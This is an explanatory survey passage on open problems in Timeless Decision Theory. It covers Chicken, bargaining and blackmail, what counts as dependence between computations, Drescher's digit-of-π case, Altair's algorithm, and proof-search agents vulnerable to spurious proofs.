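In the game of Chicken, TDT's answer depends on which graph is used, and TDT has no rule for choosing the graph. Two drivers speed towards each other. Each wants the other to swerve, and both crash if neither does. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window wins, because the other then has to swerve. If the TDT graph has an arrow from driver A's output to driver B's act, A goes straight and B swerves. If the arrow runs from B to A instead, B goes straight. If the graph has both arrows, it contains a loop.

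Dai suggested that if A can simulate B but B can't simulate A, B moves first in logical order, because A will know B's decision and has to take it as given. In Chicken, the driver with less computing power therefore wins. Dai called this result "stupid winners" and took it as a sign that something was wrong, since an agent can always use less computing power than it has. Commenters found games that instead favor the player with more computing power, such as rock-paper-scissors, where a player who can predict the other always wins.

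Yudkowsky doubted that TDT leads to stupid winners. One of his guiding intuitions was that more computing power, knowledge or self-control shouldn't harm a rational agent. He thought that if both drivers want to move first, probably neither will. He suggested that the answer might involve randomising, as in ordinary games with simultaneous moves, but he hadn't worked this out.

Dai found a similar problem in his own theory, UDT. Two players with correlated but not identical programs play the prisoner's dilemma in turn, and the second can simulate the first. Once it does, it knows the first player's move, so the correlation disappears and it defects. The first player expects this and defects too, and both get 1. TDT could avoid this result, because the second player would recompute the first player's move if that move were downstream of its own output. But TDT doesn't specify whether the move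 is downstream.

Letting programs read each other's code doesn't settle the order either. Chicken has one ordinary equilibrium in which A swerves and one in which B does, and both remain equilibria between programs that ignore the code they read.

### Dividing a good, and threats

Another item on the July list came from the economist Robin Hanson. Ten selfish agents divide a pie by majority vote. Six of them agree to take a sixth each. Two of the six then offer the four who were left out an eighth each and keep a quarter each for themselves, so all six members of the new majority gain. Next, two of the agents with an eighth join the four who now have nothing, and those six take a sixth each. Any majority's division can lose to another majority's in this way.

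Yudkowsky had no answer to this, and ordinary game theory has no stable one. Symmetry doesn't help much. If the ten were copies and none of them knew which seat it was in, every division would be worth a tenth of the pie on average, so a TDT agent would have no reason to prefer one division over another. If they knew their seats, they would have different inputs, and the regress about how each responds to the others would return.

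Bargaining can also arise in the prisoner's dilemma, as Vladimir Nesov pointed out in 2009. If players may randomise, mutual cooperation is only one of many outcomes that can't be improved for both. Suppose A always cooperates and B defects with probability *q*. A then earns 5 × (1 − *q*) and B earns 5 + *q*. At *q* = 0.7, A earns 1.5 and B earns 5.7. No other arrangement would be better for both, and A still earns more than the 1 it would get from mutual defection. The same is true for any *q* below 0.8. Exact copies that know of no difference between them can settle on *q* = 0 by symmetry. For two different agents, TDT is compatible with the whole range, and Nesov saw no reason to expect pure cooperation.

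Letting programs read each other's code doesn't narrow this range. B can submit a program that defects against A's program 70% of the time and against any other program all the time, while A can submit one that cooperates only with B's. Each would get at most 1 by switching programs, so the unequal deal is a program equilibrium. One commenter on the July list, who had handled the symmetric case with self-referring programs, thought the asymmetric case was hard because fair division is hard. The same trick would work if everyone accepted a particular division as fair.

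B might back up its demand with a threat to defect outright unless A puts up with the 70%. What TDT recommends to A depends on how B came to make the threat:

| | B demands 70% only if it predicts that A will give in | B demands 70% whatever it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| A gives in | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| A holds out for full cooperation | 5 | 1 |

In the first column, B's demand depends on A's output. A therefore recomputes the demand for each output it considers, as the hitchhiker does with the rescue, and refuses. Schwarz lists refusing blackmail among the recommendations of functional decision theory (FDT), and the same reasoning applies to TDT when the blackmailer responds to a prediction in this way. In the second column, B's demand doesn't depend on A's output, so TDT tells A to give in. Giving in is the better choice at that moment but a bad policy, because it rewards opponents for fixing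 their demands without considering the reply.

Yudkowsky wanted to avoid this. In the thread under *Ingredients*, he wrote that an agent should respond to offers it wants others to make, such as a mutually profitable trade of silver for gold, but not to most threats. It might decide in advance to refuse a ransom and die along with the blackmailer, even if the blackmailer had decided in advance to ignore its decision. The TDT formula doesn't produce that refusal when the threat is already fixed, and he gave no test for telling a threat from an offer.

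A policy of refusing also helps A only if A adopts it first. Each agent therefore has reason to commit before thinking about the other's policy, A to refusing and B to its demand, and if both do so, they get 1 each. Dai's later list includes these "commitment races", and he remarks there that game theory is generally more confusing for UDT agents than for CDT agents. As far as he knew, nobody had a definitive solution.

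## Deciding which other processes change with the agent's decision

Every calculation so far has assumed what changes with the agent's output. A perfect copy of the agent changes, the gum-chewer's gene doesn't, and the driver in the desert changes with some probability *g*. The thought experiments give these answers, but an agent that meets a real predictor has to work them out for itself, and few real predictors will be exact copies of it.

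Yudkowsky and Soares use "subjunctive dependence" for the relation between two processes whose outputs would change together because they run the same computation or related ones. TDT relies on the same relation but has no special term for it. According to *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, the agent should treat its choice as fixing the result of its computation wherever that computation runs, and also the results of "other computations dependent on that logical computation". The meaning of "dependent" here is a large part of what TDT leaves open.

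### Simulations that aren't exact

If another process is an exact copy of the agent, the graph needs one output node with an arrow to each of them. If the process only roughly simulates the agent, Yudkowsky draws an arrow from the agent's computation to the simulation, though he admits that this is somewhat ad hoc.

The arithmetic is no harder than before. An arrow comes with a probability table, so suppose that the simulation returns "one box" 95% of the time if Andy's computation returns "one box", and 30% of the time if it returns "both boxes". With the usual prizes:

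EU(one box) = 0.95 × $1,000,000 = $950,000

EU(both boxes) = 0.30 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $301,000

Andy takes one box, and would do so as long as the first percentage exceeds the second by more than a tenth of a percentage point.

It is harder to say where the two percentages come from. The Predictor's record with other people is the obvious source, but that record could be the same if the Predictor had only looked at their ages, without simulating anyone, and TDT is meant to ignore that kind of success. The table is supposed to show what the simulation would return for one particular Andy if his computation returned each of two results, only one of which is possible.

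The arrow also has a direction, which arithmetic doesn't determine. Imagine a calculator that rounds both numbers to the nearest ten before it multiplies. Given 678 × 987, it works out 680 × 990 and shows 673,200. The rough and exact answers are good evidence about each other. But suppose 678 × 987 had been 669,168 instead of 669,186. One could say that 680 × 990 would still have been 673,200, because it is a different calculation. By the same reasoning, a rough simulation of Andy would have returned the same thing whatever Andy's own computation returned, and he should take both boxes.

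### Which computation is the agent's?

To determine what else depends on the agent's computation, one must first specify that computation. The economist Robin Hanson argued in *What Program Are You?* (2009) that there is no unique way to do this. One can describe a physical object as a program running on data, but can draw the line between the two almost anywhere. At one extreme, everything in the universe runs the same program, the laws of physics, and objects differ only in their data. At the other, each physical state is a separate program with no data.

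It can matter a great deal which processes are treated as changing with the agent's decision. Suppose Andy plays a prisoner's dilemma against Beth. They learned to reason about games from the same teacher but have had different lives.

| Andy's program | His data | Who else runs the program |
|---|---|---|
| The laws of physics | The arrangement of his atoms | Everything |
| His way of reasoning about games | His memories and surroundings | Beth, and the teacher's other pupils |
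| His complete state | None | An exact duplicate, if there is one |

If Andy uses the second row and thinks the differences in data won't affect the result, he should cooperate, since Beth will do whatever he does. If he uses the third row, Beth's choice doesn't change with his, so he should defect. The first row doesn't help him, because a program that rocks also run doesn't return "cooperate" or "defect".

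Yudkowsky defines a computation as an algorithm with all its inputs fixed, which corresponds to the third row. Taken literally, this definition is too strict. Two copies of one program in a red room and a blue room have different inputs, so they count as different computations, but the colour of the walls shouldn't stop them from cooperating.

One defender of FDT has shown how an agent could deal with such differences. The agent, which is in the red room, supposes that its program cooperates. It then imagines a complete record of the program's steps. If it swaps "red" and "blue" throughout, the result is still a correct record of the program running, so the program also cooperates in the blue room. The same method works if the twin's program is in another programming language, as long as the agent can prove that translation never changes what a program does. The argument works equally well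 for TDT. But it requires the program to treat red and blue alike, and Andy can't prove anything similar about his memories and Beth's.

The forum post *notes on can you control the past* uses the predictor's method to determine which description is relevant. Its writer feels like a whole person "wrapped around The Algorithm", which is the part the predictor looked at. The box is full because The Algorithm takes one box, and the person, who is a longer calculation, follows it. The post compares this to someone who uses a calculator to check whether 7 divides 1331 and bets on the answer. Later, someone else makes the same check while working out whether 1331 is prime. It would be odd to say that this longer calculation caused the bet, even though both involve the same check.

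Perhaps Andy can ask which part of his reasoning the Predictor examined, and whether he will act on it, instead of choosing among Hanson's descriptions in the abstract. This is good advice when the part they share is as definite as dividing by 7. If Andy might still overrule that part, he again has to estimate how strongly his choice is linked to the forecast.

### Dependence as inference, and a digit of π

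Yudkowsky did define dependence without picking out a program. When Drescher asked him what it takes for one computation, D, to depend on another, C, he answered that D depends on C if supposing that C has various outputs lets us infer new facts about D's output, given what we know so far. The two computations needn't resemble each other. In the neatest case, we can infer exactly what D returns from each possible output of C.

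In *A problem with Timeless Decision Theory (TDT)* (2010), Drescher describes a case in which this definition goes badly wrong. It is a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent can see into both boxes. The Predictor has two modules:

- D returns "true" if the agent would take only the large box on seeing $1,000,000 in it. It is never wrong.
- E returns "true" if a certain digit of π is zero. The digit is so far along that the agent can't work it out, and gives it a 10% chance of being zero.

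The Predictor puts the million in the large box if exactly one of the two modules returns "true". The agent sees the million.

The agent now knows that exactly one of D and E is true. If its computation returns "one box", then D is true, so E is false and the digit isn't zero. If its computation returns "both boxes", then D is false, so E is true and the digit is zero. The agent can infer what E returns from either output, so by Yudkowsky's definition the digit of π depends on the agent's decision. TDT then requires the agent to change E along with its own output. An agent that badly wants the digit to be zero will therefore take both boxes to make it zero.

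Dai modelled this wish as a bonus of a billion dollars if the digit is zero. The agent's calculation is then as follows:

| | Output "one box" | Output "both boxes" |
|---|---|---|
| D | true | false |
| E, by the definition | false | true |
| Large box | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Bonus | $0 | $1,000,000,000 |
| Total | $1,000,000 | $1,001,001,000 |

By this table the agent would take both boxes even without the bonus, because the large box stays full and the small one adds $1,000.

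But nobody can choose a digit of π. Drescher suggests imagining many agents, each with a different digit. About a tenth of the digits will be zero whatever the agents are like, so one-boxers and two-boxers collect the bonus equally often. Leaving the bonus out, and assuming that anyone who finds the large box empty takes both, the two kinds of agent do as follows:

| On seeing the million, the agent takes | Digit isn't zero (90%) | Digit is zero (10%) | Average |
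|---|---|---|---|
| Only the large box | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $900,100 |
| Both boxes | $1,000 | $1,001,000 | $101,000 |

One commenter objected that the agent has already seen the million. Two-boxers who see it always have a zero digit, so they also get the bonus and end up the richest agents. Drescher replied that this ignores what would have been in the box if the agent had been a two-boxer. This is the familiar dispute about boxes with visible contents. A TDT agent is supposed to recompute what is in the box, so it should agree with Drescher, but it doesn't because the definition makes the wrong thing depend on the agent's output.

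### Yudkowsky's two repairs

Yudkowsky agreed that this part of the theory was unfinished and suggested two ways to repair it. The first was to build a causal graph of mathematics, recording which facts make which other facts true. D and E would be separate in this graph, so changing one wouldn't affect the other.

Drescher doubted that mathematical counterfactuals were coherent, and he didn't see what would keep the graph free of loops. A commenter added that anything follows from a contradiction, so the graph would give no information about what follows from a change. Drescher also asked why anyone with such a graph would still need TDT, since they could use the graph to check directly whether "my computation returns 'one box'" leads to "I get a million dollars", and then choose the best option. Dai later noticed that Yudkowsky hadn't answered this question, and said he still wasn't sure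 why TDT needed the extra machinery.

Yudkowsky preferred his second repair, which treats what the agent learns by mathematical reasoning differently from what it learns by observation. The agent knows that exactly one of D and E is true only because it looked into a box. So the graph should have arrows from both D and E to the box. Setting the agent's output then changes D and the contents of the box but not the digit, and the agent takes one box.

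This gives the right answer, but Drescher questioned the distinction between learning a fact by mathematics and learning it by observation. If an automatic theorem prover reports that a conjecture is true, it is unclear whether its user has learned this by mathematics or by looking at a screen. Similarly, the Predictor could calculate from the laws of physics and the initial state of the universe that the box will be full, and tell the agent so. The agent could then rely on a mathematical fact without looking in the box, and could again make the inference about π.

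In reply, Yudkowsky worked towards a more specific rule. Once something in the world has finished running the agent's computation, the agent should treat the result as a physical event and treat anything that uses the result as an effect of that event. The idea is that the agent's decision controls something only if the link between them doesn't depend on someone having already run the computation. Yudkowsky wrote that without some such restriction, the decision would become "correlated" with the price of fish.

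He thought the rule looked a little ad hoc, but found that it also dealt with another problem. Suppose a reliable predictor tells the agent that it will make the same move in a prisoner's dilemma as Agent X. X might be a piece of paper with "Defect" written on it, and the predictor could have simulated the agent, looked at the paper and noticed that they match. Under the rule, the agent's move and the paper's are separate causes of the predictor's report, so cooperating wouldn't change the paper, and the agent should defect. Suppose instead that the agent studies its own program and X's and proves that they return the same move, without finding out which move. Nobody has run the computation yet, so the agent should cooperate.

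Some commenters thought the agent should cooperate in both cases because, if the report is reliable, the players' moves will match, and mutual cooperation is better than mutual defection. An EDT agent would reason this way. The argument is poor if X is a piece of paper, since cooperating would only make the report false.

Drescher still thought the repair was circular. The rule applies to observations that depend on the agent's decision, so the agent must know what depends on its decision before applying it. He told Yudkowsky that the theory "gives wildly different answers" depending on how this was settled, and asked him to sketch each repaired version in one place. Yudkowsky's last suggestion in the thread was to put mathematical uncertainty, where inferences can run in either direction, in a separate layer beneath the causal graph of physical events. Anything the agent learned from the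 consequences of its decision would stay in the causal graph. He could only hope that this was a special case of something more elegant.

Replacing TDT with UDT doesn't remove the difficulty. Dai modelled Drescher's case as a world program in which the Predictor's forecast and the agent's act both call the agent's program, S, and UDT correctly recommended one box. Drescher then considered the ordinary problem with visible contents, and wrote a second world program in which the forecast uses a fixed program, S1, that happens to be the same as S. Both versions have the same physical events and the same payoff for whatever S actually returns. They differ only in what would have happened if S had returned something else, and in the second one the agent should take both boxes. A commenter said that the problem must be underspecified if it allows two such translations. Drescher answered that the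 solution was underspecified, because a decision theory is supposed to provide a way to work out what would follow from each choice.

### Calculators with different minus signs

MacAskill argues that FDT is indeterminate even when a predictor seems to be simulating the agent, because there is no fact about whether two physical processes run the same algorithm. He describes an ordinary calculator and one from a foreign country that is identical, except that it prints a minus sign exactly when the ordinary one wouldn't. Given 678 × 987, the foreign calculator shows −669186.

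If the sign means the same there as here, the foreign calculator computes the negative of the answer, which is a different algorithm. But if people in that country use the sign to mark positive numbers, the two calculators run the same algorithm and differ only in notation. MacAskill thinks nothing beyond the two physical machines could make one description correct. The same would hold for a Predictor's simulation, so whether FDT recommends one box or two would depend on how somebody chose to read the simulation's symbols.

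A reader replying to a later essay that repeats the argument thought philosophers already had an answer. According to David Chalmers, whether a physical system implements a computation depends on how the system's internal parts change from one state to the next. The reader said that, by this account, the two calculators run the same algorithm with different labels.

Another reply is that the agent doesn't need to know whether the algorithms are the same. Anyone who learns what one calculator shows can work out what the other shows, whatever the minus sign means. This defends TDT particularly well, because Yudkowsky defined dependence by what the agent can infer and didn't require two computations to be identical. In a TDT graph, arrows would run from a node for 678 × 987 to both displays, and the table for the foreign display would add the minus sign. TDT could handle a Predictor that wrote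 "no" for "one box" as easily as one that wrote in French.

MacAskill makes a related argument that is harder to answer. Most accounts of computation match physical states to computational states. This can be done in many ways, so one physical process may run many algorithms at once. Part of the US economy might happen to have the same structure as the agent's algorithm. In the impossible world where the algorithm returns something else, the economy would then be different too, but that difference is clearly irrelevant to which boxes the agent should choose.

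A match that could be found only by comparing the completed histories of the economy and the agent wouldn't help the agent predict anything, and Yudkowsky's definition wouldn't count it as dependence. If the agent knew about the match beforehand, it could infer something about the economy from its own decision. It would then have to decide whether the economy really depended on its choice or was more like Drescher's digit of π.

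MacAskill also points out that a predictor can do well without running anything like the agent's algorithm. In his example, Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both, and the Predictor knows only where people come from. FDT would then most naturally recommend taking both boxes. He thinks this undermines the theory, because the appeal of taking one box never seemed to depend on how the Predictor works. Abram Demski, who has worked on decision theory at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, suggested to him that FDT's defenders could accept the recommendation.

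TDT also recommends taking both boxes here, as it does when the Predictor goes by age. This seems right even by the standard of who ends up rich. The Predictor fills the opaque box for every Scot, so a Scot leaves with $1,001,000 by taking both boxes and $1,000,000 by taking only the opaque one. MacAskill is correct that many people don't intuitively make this distinction in Newcomb's problem, but that may be because the usual story doesn't explain how the Predictor works.

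MacAskill's last objection of this kind concerns borderline cases. In his example, a physical trait makes people take one box and also mechanically puts money in that box. FDT recommends taking both boxes. He then replaces the mechanism with a person who looks at the trait and puts the money in by hand, and makes this person gradually more sophisticated until they are a full Predictor. At some point FDT must switch to recommending one box, and he finds it implausible that so small a change could matter so much.

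TDT has no method for finding *g*, the probability that the forecast follows the agent's output, when the predictor is halfway between reacting to a trait and simulating the agent. The switch from taking both boxes to taking one as *g* rises needn't itself be a problem. It happens at *g* = 0.001, where both choices have the same expected value, so it hardly matters which the agent chooses. Any theory that maximises expected utility has switches like this, for instance when the chance of rain becomes just high enough to justify carrying an umbrella.

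Demski has also suggested that dependences between computations may be subjective, as probabilities are. Two people can reasonably give different probabilities for rain, and few people would call EDT indeterminate for that reason. A TDT agent could likewise use its own judgement about how a forecast depends on its output. MacAskill's objection that there is no objective fact about these dependences would then be much weaker.

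Treating dependence as subjective, however, makes it harder to check. Someone with bad probabilities for rain will lose bets in the long run. Bets can also test how often a Predictor's forecasts match people's choices, but they can't test what the Predictor would have forecast if someone had chosen differently. And if a subjective dependence is just the probability of one output given another, it is hard to see how the theory differs from EDT.

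### Filling the gap with correlation

In *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, a June 2026 essay on the blog Bentham's Bulldog, the blogger asks how anyone could know what other functions would return in the impossible world where the agent's function returned something different. Those functions might belong to the agent's brother or to an almost exact copy of the agent. The blogger thinks that this question has no answer, and that FDT therefore recommends nothing, even in Newcomb's problem, unless the Predictor runs an exact simulation. The blogger also argues that calling this an open problem is no excuse, because the theory needs the answer to get any result at all.

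TDT has the same exception for exact copies. If both are running one computation, the agent doesn't have to ask how a second function would respond. For rough simulations, drivers who read faces and opponents who merely reason in a similar way, TDT needs arrows that Yudkowsky has no general method for drawing. The objection therefore applies to most realistic uses of TDT, though not to the cases in which somebody has already drawn the graph. (Some readers replied that nobody has explained where causal graphs come from either, so CDT has a similar gap.)

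One reader proposed that the agent assume its source code, run on its actual inputs, returns "one box", see what else it can then infer about the forecast, and act accordingly. This method is close to Yudkowsky's definition of dependence and works well for forecasts in unfamiliar notation. But the agent could infer the digit of π in the same way, so the method needs some restriction like the ones Yudkowsky was trying out in 2010.

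The 2026 essay also describes an agent playing a prisoner's dilemma against someone who has been psychologically identical to it until now, and who defects. It seems that the agent should defect too. But if it defects, the two are running the same algorithm, so it should cooperate, and if it cooperates, they are running different algorithms, so it should defect. TDT avoids this circularity because two computations are the same if they have the same algorithm and inputs, which are settled before either player moves. If the players share a computation, the agent compares both cooperating with both defecting, and cooperates. If the other player defects anyway, either one of them has malfunctioned or they weren't running the same computation.

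The blogger then considers using ordinary probabilities as the natural way to fill the gap. The agent compares how much money it would expect if it learned that its algorithm returns "one box" with how much it would expect if it learned that its algorithm returns "both boxes". The blogger argues that this turns FDT into "updateless EDT", which picks the act that would have been the best news at the beginning of time.

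Its example is a gene that makes people likely to take both boxes. The Predictor looks only at whether the agent has the gene. In the essay's version of Newcomb's problem, the opaque box holds $2,000 or nothing and the other box holds $1,000. Suppose that half of all people have the gene, that 90% of carriers take both boxes and 90% of non-carriers take one, and that the Predictor fills the opaque box for non-carriers. Someone who learns that their algorithm returns "one box" is 90% likely to lack the gene, so:

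Learning "one box": 0.9 × $2,000 = $1,800

Learning "both boxes": $1,000 + 0.1 × $2,000 = $1,200

The agent takes one box, but FDT is supposed to recommend both, because the agent's choice doesn't affect its genes and nobody else is running its algorithm. If the agent keeps its probability of having the gene fixed at one half, it expects $1,000 from one box and $2,000 from both.

The blogger gives a version of the smoking problem that arises even if the agent excludes the gene by counting only correlations with other algorithms. In this version, an algorithm checks whether a person has a certain lesion and, if so, damages their health and makes them more likely to smoke. Smoking is then evidence about that algorithm's output, so the agent would give up smoking, although smoking does no harm.

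These examples defeat the proposal to use correlations, but *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory* describes a version of TDT that uses surgery instead. The gene and the lesion are both upstream of the output, so a TDT agent takes both boxes and smokes. Replacing the surgery with conditional probabilities would produce something closer to ordinary EDT than to its updateless form, because TDT agents normally use what they have observed, as they do when they refuse to pay in counterfactual mugging.

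The essay raises a further difficulty by comparing two predictors. One looks at the gene and the other runs a simulation, but their forecasts are always identical, including the wrong ones. Even so, FDT appears to recommend taking both boxes with the first and one box with the second. A reader replied that if the simulation always agrees with the gene, then following FDT evidently makes no difference to what the simulation does, so the agent should take both boxes in either case. This reply is reasonable and also applies to TDT. It means that an agent can't draw an arrow to a forecast just because it knows that the predictor ran a simulation.

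Someone might hope that a TDT agent could use correlations, because it begins by conditioning on its own starting state. If it can tell from its source code that it has the gene, its decision provides no further evidence about the gene, but still provides evidence about what an exact simulation of it returned. The agent could then distinguish the gene from the simulation without a graph.

This works only if the agent can see what its source code implies. If the agent has read the code but can't tell whether the code is the kind that carriers have, or which boxes the agent will take, learning that the code returns "both boxes" would still raise the chance of the gene from 50% to 90%. The independence rule fails here for the same reason it failed for the inspected calculators. The gene and the simulation are both correlated with the agent's output, and whoever draws the graph has to put the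 simulation downstream and leave the gene where it is.

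## Versions precise enough to run, and what each must be given

A person who knows the story can put the simulation downstream of the output node and leave the gene upstream. A program that applies TDT needs the finished graph, instructions for drawing one, or a way to do without graphs. Researchers have tried all three, and the resulting versions differ mainly in what the user has to supply.

### Altair's algorithm

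Altair (2023), in *A Comparison of Decision Algorithms on Newcomblike Problems*, a paper that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute first issued in 2013, treats EDT, CDT and TDT as three algorithms that take the same input and finish with the same sum. The input is a causal graph with its probability tables, a label on the node for the agent's decision, a list of possible acts and a utility for every outcome. The output is the act with the highest expected utility. EDT uses the graph as it stands, CDT performs surgery on the decision node, and TDT first adds nodes for the results of calculations. Altair describes the TDT procedure in prose, which comes to these lines:

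1. Go through the graph and mark every node whose value is the result of a calculation.
2. Sort the marked nodes into groups, so that all the nodes in a group hold the result of the same calculation.
3. For each group, add an output node with an arrow to every node in the group.
4. Give each output node a prior probability for each of its possible results.
5. Find the output node that stands for TDT's own decision in this situation, and make it the decision node.
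6. Delete any arrows into the decision node.
7. Set the decision node to each act in turn, read the probability of each outcome off the graph, and add up the utilities weighted by these probabilities.
8. Return the act with the highest total.

Altair runs this on the prisoner's dilemma. The graph has one node for TDT's output and another, "Not TDT", for the output of whatever other algorithm the opponent may be using. Both have arrows to the opponent's act. Altair leaves the payoffs and probabilities as letters, but we can use Dai's payoffs and assume that the opponent has a 40% chance of running TDT and that the other algorithm cooperates half the time. If TDT's output is "cooperate", the opponent cooperates with probability 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7. If the output is "defect", that probability is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3.

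EU(cooperate) = 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 0 = 3.5

EU(defect) = 0.3 × 6 + 0.7 × 1 = 2.5

The agent cooperates, as it should when the chance of meeting its own computation is above 0.2.

A computer could carry out lines 6 to 8 today. Altair concedes that deciding where to put the output nodes, and with what conditional probabilities, is "not yet an algorithmic process", which leaves lines 1 to 5 to the user. The priors in line 4 must come from some other reasoning process, presumably the one that produced the graph. Line 2 puts two nodes together only if they hold the result of the same calculation, so it doesn't cover an opponent who merely reasons in a similar way. Line 1 is unclear if the universe is deterministic, because every event, including a coin toss, is then the result of a calculation. Altair lists as an open problem when to treat a cause as chance and when to treat it as unknown mathematics.

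The algorithm also lacks two parts of Yudkowsky's version, a step for conditioning on the starting state of the agent's computation and a rule about observations. In the hitchhiker problem, the user would have to decide whether to enter the rescue as a known fact, and the verdict depends on that choice.

### Searching for proofs instead of drawing a graph

Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein, both then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, tried to formalise UDT without the graph in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2014) and a shorter version, *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* (2015). Both UDT and TDT involve supposing that the agent's algorithm has a different output, so the difficulties with that supposition also apply to TDT.

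Soares and Fallenstein drop the graph for a reason similar to one Drescher had raised in a question to Yudkowsky. The environment that contains the agent is an algorithm that computes the agent's payoff. Someone with a general method for working out how a different output from the agent would affect every other algorithm could therefore apply it directly to the environment to find the payoff, without a graph. Soares and Fallenstein use logical proof as the method.

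The input is the source code of the environment, the source code of the agent, a list of acts and a list of outcomes from best to worst. For each outcome in turn, the procedure checks whether some act provably leads to it, and returns the first act that does. If it finds none, it returns the act that comes first in alphabetical order. Newcomb's problem with an exact simulation looks like this as a pair of programs:

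```
world():
    if agent() = "one box":  box := 1,000,000;  else:  box := 0
    if agent() = "one box":  return box;        else:  return box + 1,000

agent():
    for u in 1,001,000, then 1,000,000, then 1,000, then 0:
        for a in "both boxes", then "one box":
            if there is a proof of "agent() = a → world() = u":
                return a
    return "both boxes"
```

The first line of world() is the Predictor's simulation, and the second is the agent's own choice. The arrow means "if ... then" in formal logic. The proofs are in Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers that can also express statements about programs. The agent's code refers to itself, which is possible by a theorem of Stephen Kleene's.

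| Statement, in the order checked | Is there a proof? |
|---|---|
| both boxes → $1,001,000 | no |
| one box → $1,001,000 | no |
| both boxes → $1,000,000 | no |
| one box → $1,000,000 | yes, so the agent returns "one box" |

The last statement has a short proof. If agent() is "one box", the first line of world() fills the box and the second line returns its contents.

This agent does not need to be told where its copies are. If the Predictor's simulation were written in another programming language, or its code were disguised, a proof of the payoff would have to establish that the simulation gives the same result as the agent. The agent therefore does not need lines 1 to 3 of Altair's algorithm, at least when the link between the two programs is exact.

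The 2014 paper also runs the procedure on a case of blackmail. A researcher has a copy of the original source code of a wealthy trading program, and can release a virus that will cost each of them $150 million unless the program pays $100 million. The researcher releases the virus only after becoming confident that the program will pay. The possible outcomes for the program, in millions of dollars, are 0, −100 and −150. The procedure first searches for a proof that paying leads to 0 and doesn't find one, since a program that pays gets blackmailed. It then finds a proof that refusing leads to 0, and refuses. A CDT agent pays once the virus is out. By its calculation, rewriting itself beforehand wouldn't help, because the researcher's copy is of the old code.

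### How a misleading proof arises

In formal logic, "if p then q" is true whenever p is false, regardless of q. This causes no trouble in mathematics, but it can mislead an agent that compares its options using such statements. If it is provable that a program won't perform some act, it is also provable both that the act leads to a million dollars and that it leads to nothing.

Suppose someone uses the search to advise a different program, one that always takes one box. They replace agent() with this program in world() and run the same search. Peano arithmetic easily proves that the program doesn't return "both boxes". It therefore also proves "both boxes → $1,001,000", which is the first statement on the list, so the search recommends taking both boxes. But no program can get $1,001,000 in this world, and one that took both boxes would get $1,000. Soares and Fallenstein give a similar example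 with the acts High, Med and Low, which pay 3, 2 and 1. If the program always chooses Low and the search checks Med before High, the search reports that Med is best.

An agent can mislead itself in this way too. *Decision Theories*, a series of forum posts from 2012, imagines a tournament between programs that can read each other's code. An obvious entry, which the series calls "naive decision theory", tries to deduce the payoff of each of its possible outputs. If it succeeds for all of them, it picks the output with the highest payoff, and otherwise it falls back on an equilibrium of the ordinary game (a Nash equilibrium). In the series' example, the program gets $1 for output *a* and $10 for output *b*. It ought to prove both of these facts and return *b*. But it could also reason as follows:

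1. Prove that its output is *a*.
2. Prove that if its output is *a*, it gets $1.
3. Prove that if its output is *b*, it gets $0.
4. Return *a*.

Every statement the program has proved is true. The third is true because the program doesn't output *b*, and the program doesn't output *b* because it relied on that statement. A proved statement can give the wrong payoff only for an act the program doesn't perform, so running the program never reveals the error.

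Vladimir Slepnev showed how a program can prove what it will return before it has decided. He used Löb's theorem, which says that if a system can prove "if S is provable, then S is true", it can prove S. Let S be the statement "if the output is *b*, the payoff is $0". Suppose the program starts by searching for a proof of S, continues until it finds one, and then returns *a*. If S is provable, the program returns *a*, which makes S true. The system can prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem it can also prove S. The program therefore finds a proof, returns *a* and gets $1.

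A better search than the strangely designed one in Slepnev's program might find the genuine proofs sooner, because they are shorter, but it would not make the agent safe. *Decision Theories* reports a further result, by a forum member called gRR, that malicious code in the game itself can fool an agent whose search is perfectly good. In a tournament, an opponent who has read the agent's code could exploit this.

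### Repairs and their limits

One quick repair, forbidding the program from proving anything about its own output, fails. *Decision Theories* explains that a statement about numbers can encode a statement about the program, and no program can recognise every such encoding. Another repair is to have the program deduce only how the opponent will respond to each act, then look up the payoff in a table. This seems to prevent exploitation in an ordinary prisoner's dilemma. But somebody has to supply the table, and a misleading proof about what the Predictor does could still lead the program to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

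A better repair came up in the comments, where one reader credited it to Nesov under the name "playing chicken with the inconsistency". If the agent proves that it won't perform some act, it performs that act immediately. Any such proof would then have a false conclusion, so an agent with a consistent proof system never finds one. The rule also protects the agent from false payoffs wherever the genuine payoff is provable, because proofs that *b* pays $10 and that *b* pays $0 could be combined into a proof that the agent won't do *b*.

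Soares and Fallenstein explain a result of Tsvi Benson-Tilsen's showing that the search in agent() has this protection built in. Suppose there were a proof that agent() doesn't return "both boxes". Then "both boxes → $1,001,000" would be provable too. The agent checks that statement first, so it would return "both boxes" and make the original proof wrong. Since Peano arithmetic is consistent, there is no such proof. The argument requires the program being evaluated to be the one doing the search, so it doesn't apply when the search is used to advise a program that always takes one box. Soares and Fallenstein aren't sure what it would mean for such a program to be one that "could" do something else, and wonder if a rock with "Low" written on it should count as an agent.

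The repaired procedure also needs a "halting oracle", an imaginary device that reveals whether a search for a proof will ever end, because no computer can determine in general whether a proof of a statement exists. Soares and Fallenstein accept this because they want a definition of the best decision, not practical software.

The procedure also needs a proof that an act leads to a definite outcome before it can count that act as good. Suppose the Predictor is right 99% of the time and its mistakes are random. The agent then can't prove that either act leads to a particular payoff, so it defaults to the alphabetically first option, "both", and takes both boxes. A programmer could avoid this by making world() return the average payoff, which is $990,000 for one box and $11,000 for both. The search would then return "one box", but the programmer would already have specified how the forecast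 depends on the agent's output.

Soares and Fallenstein consider replacing the proofs with expected utilities, each conditional on the agent's program returning a given act. An ideal reasoner would give probability zero to the program returning any act but one, so probabilities conditional on the other acts are undefined. Soares and Fallenstein say it isn't clear which laws of logic are meant to break when we suppose that the program returns one of those other acts, or how breaking them should affect other statements.

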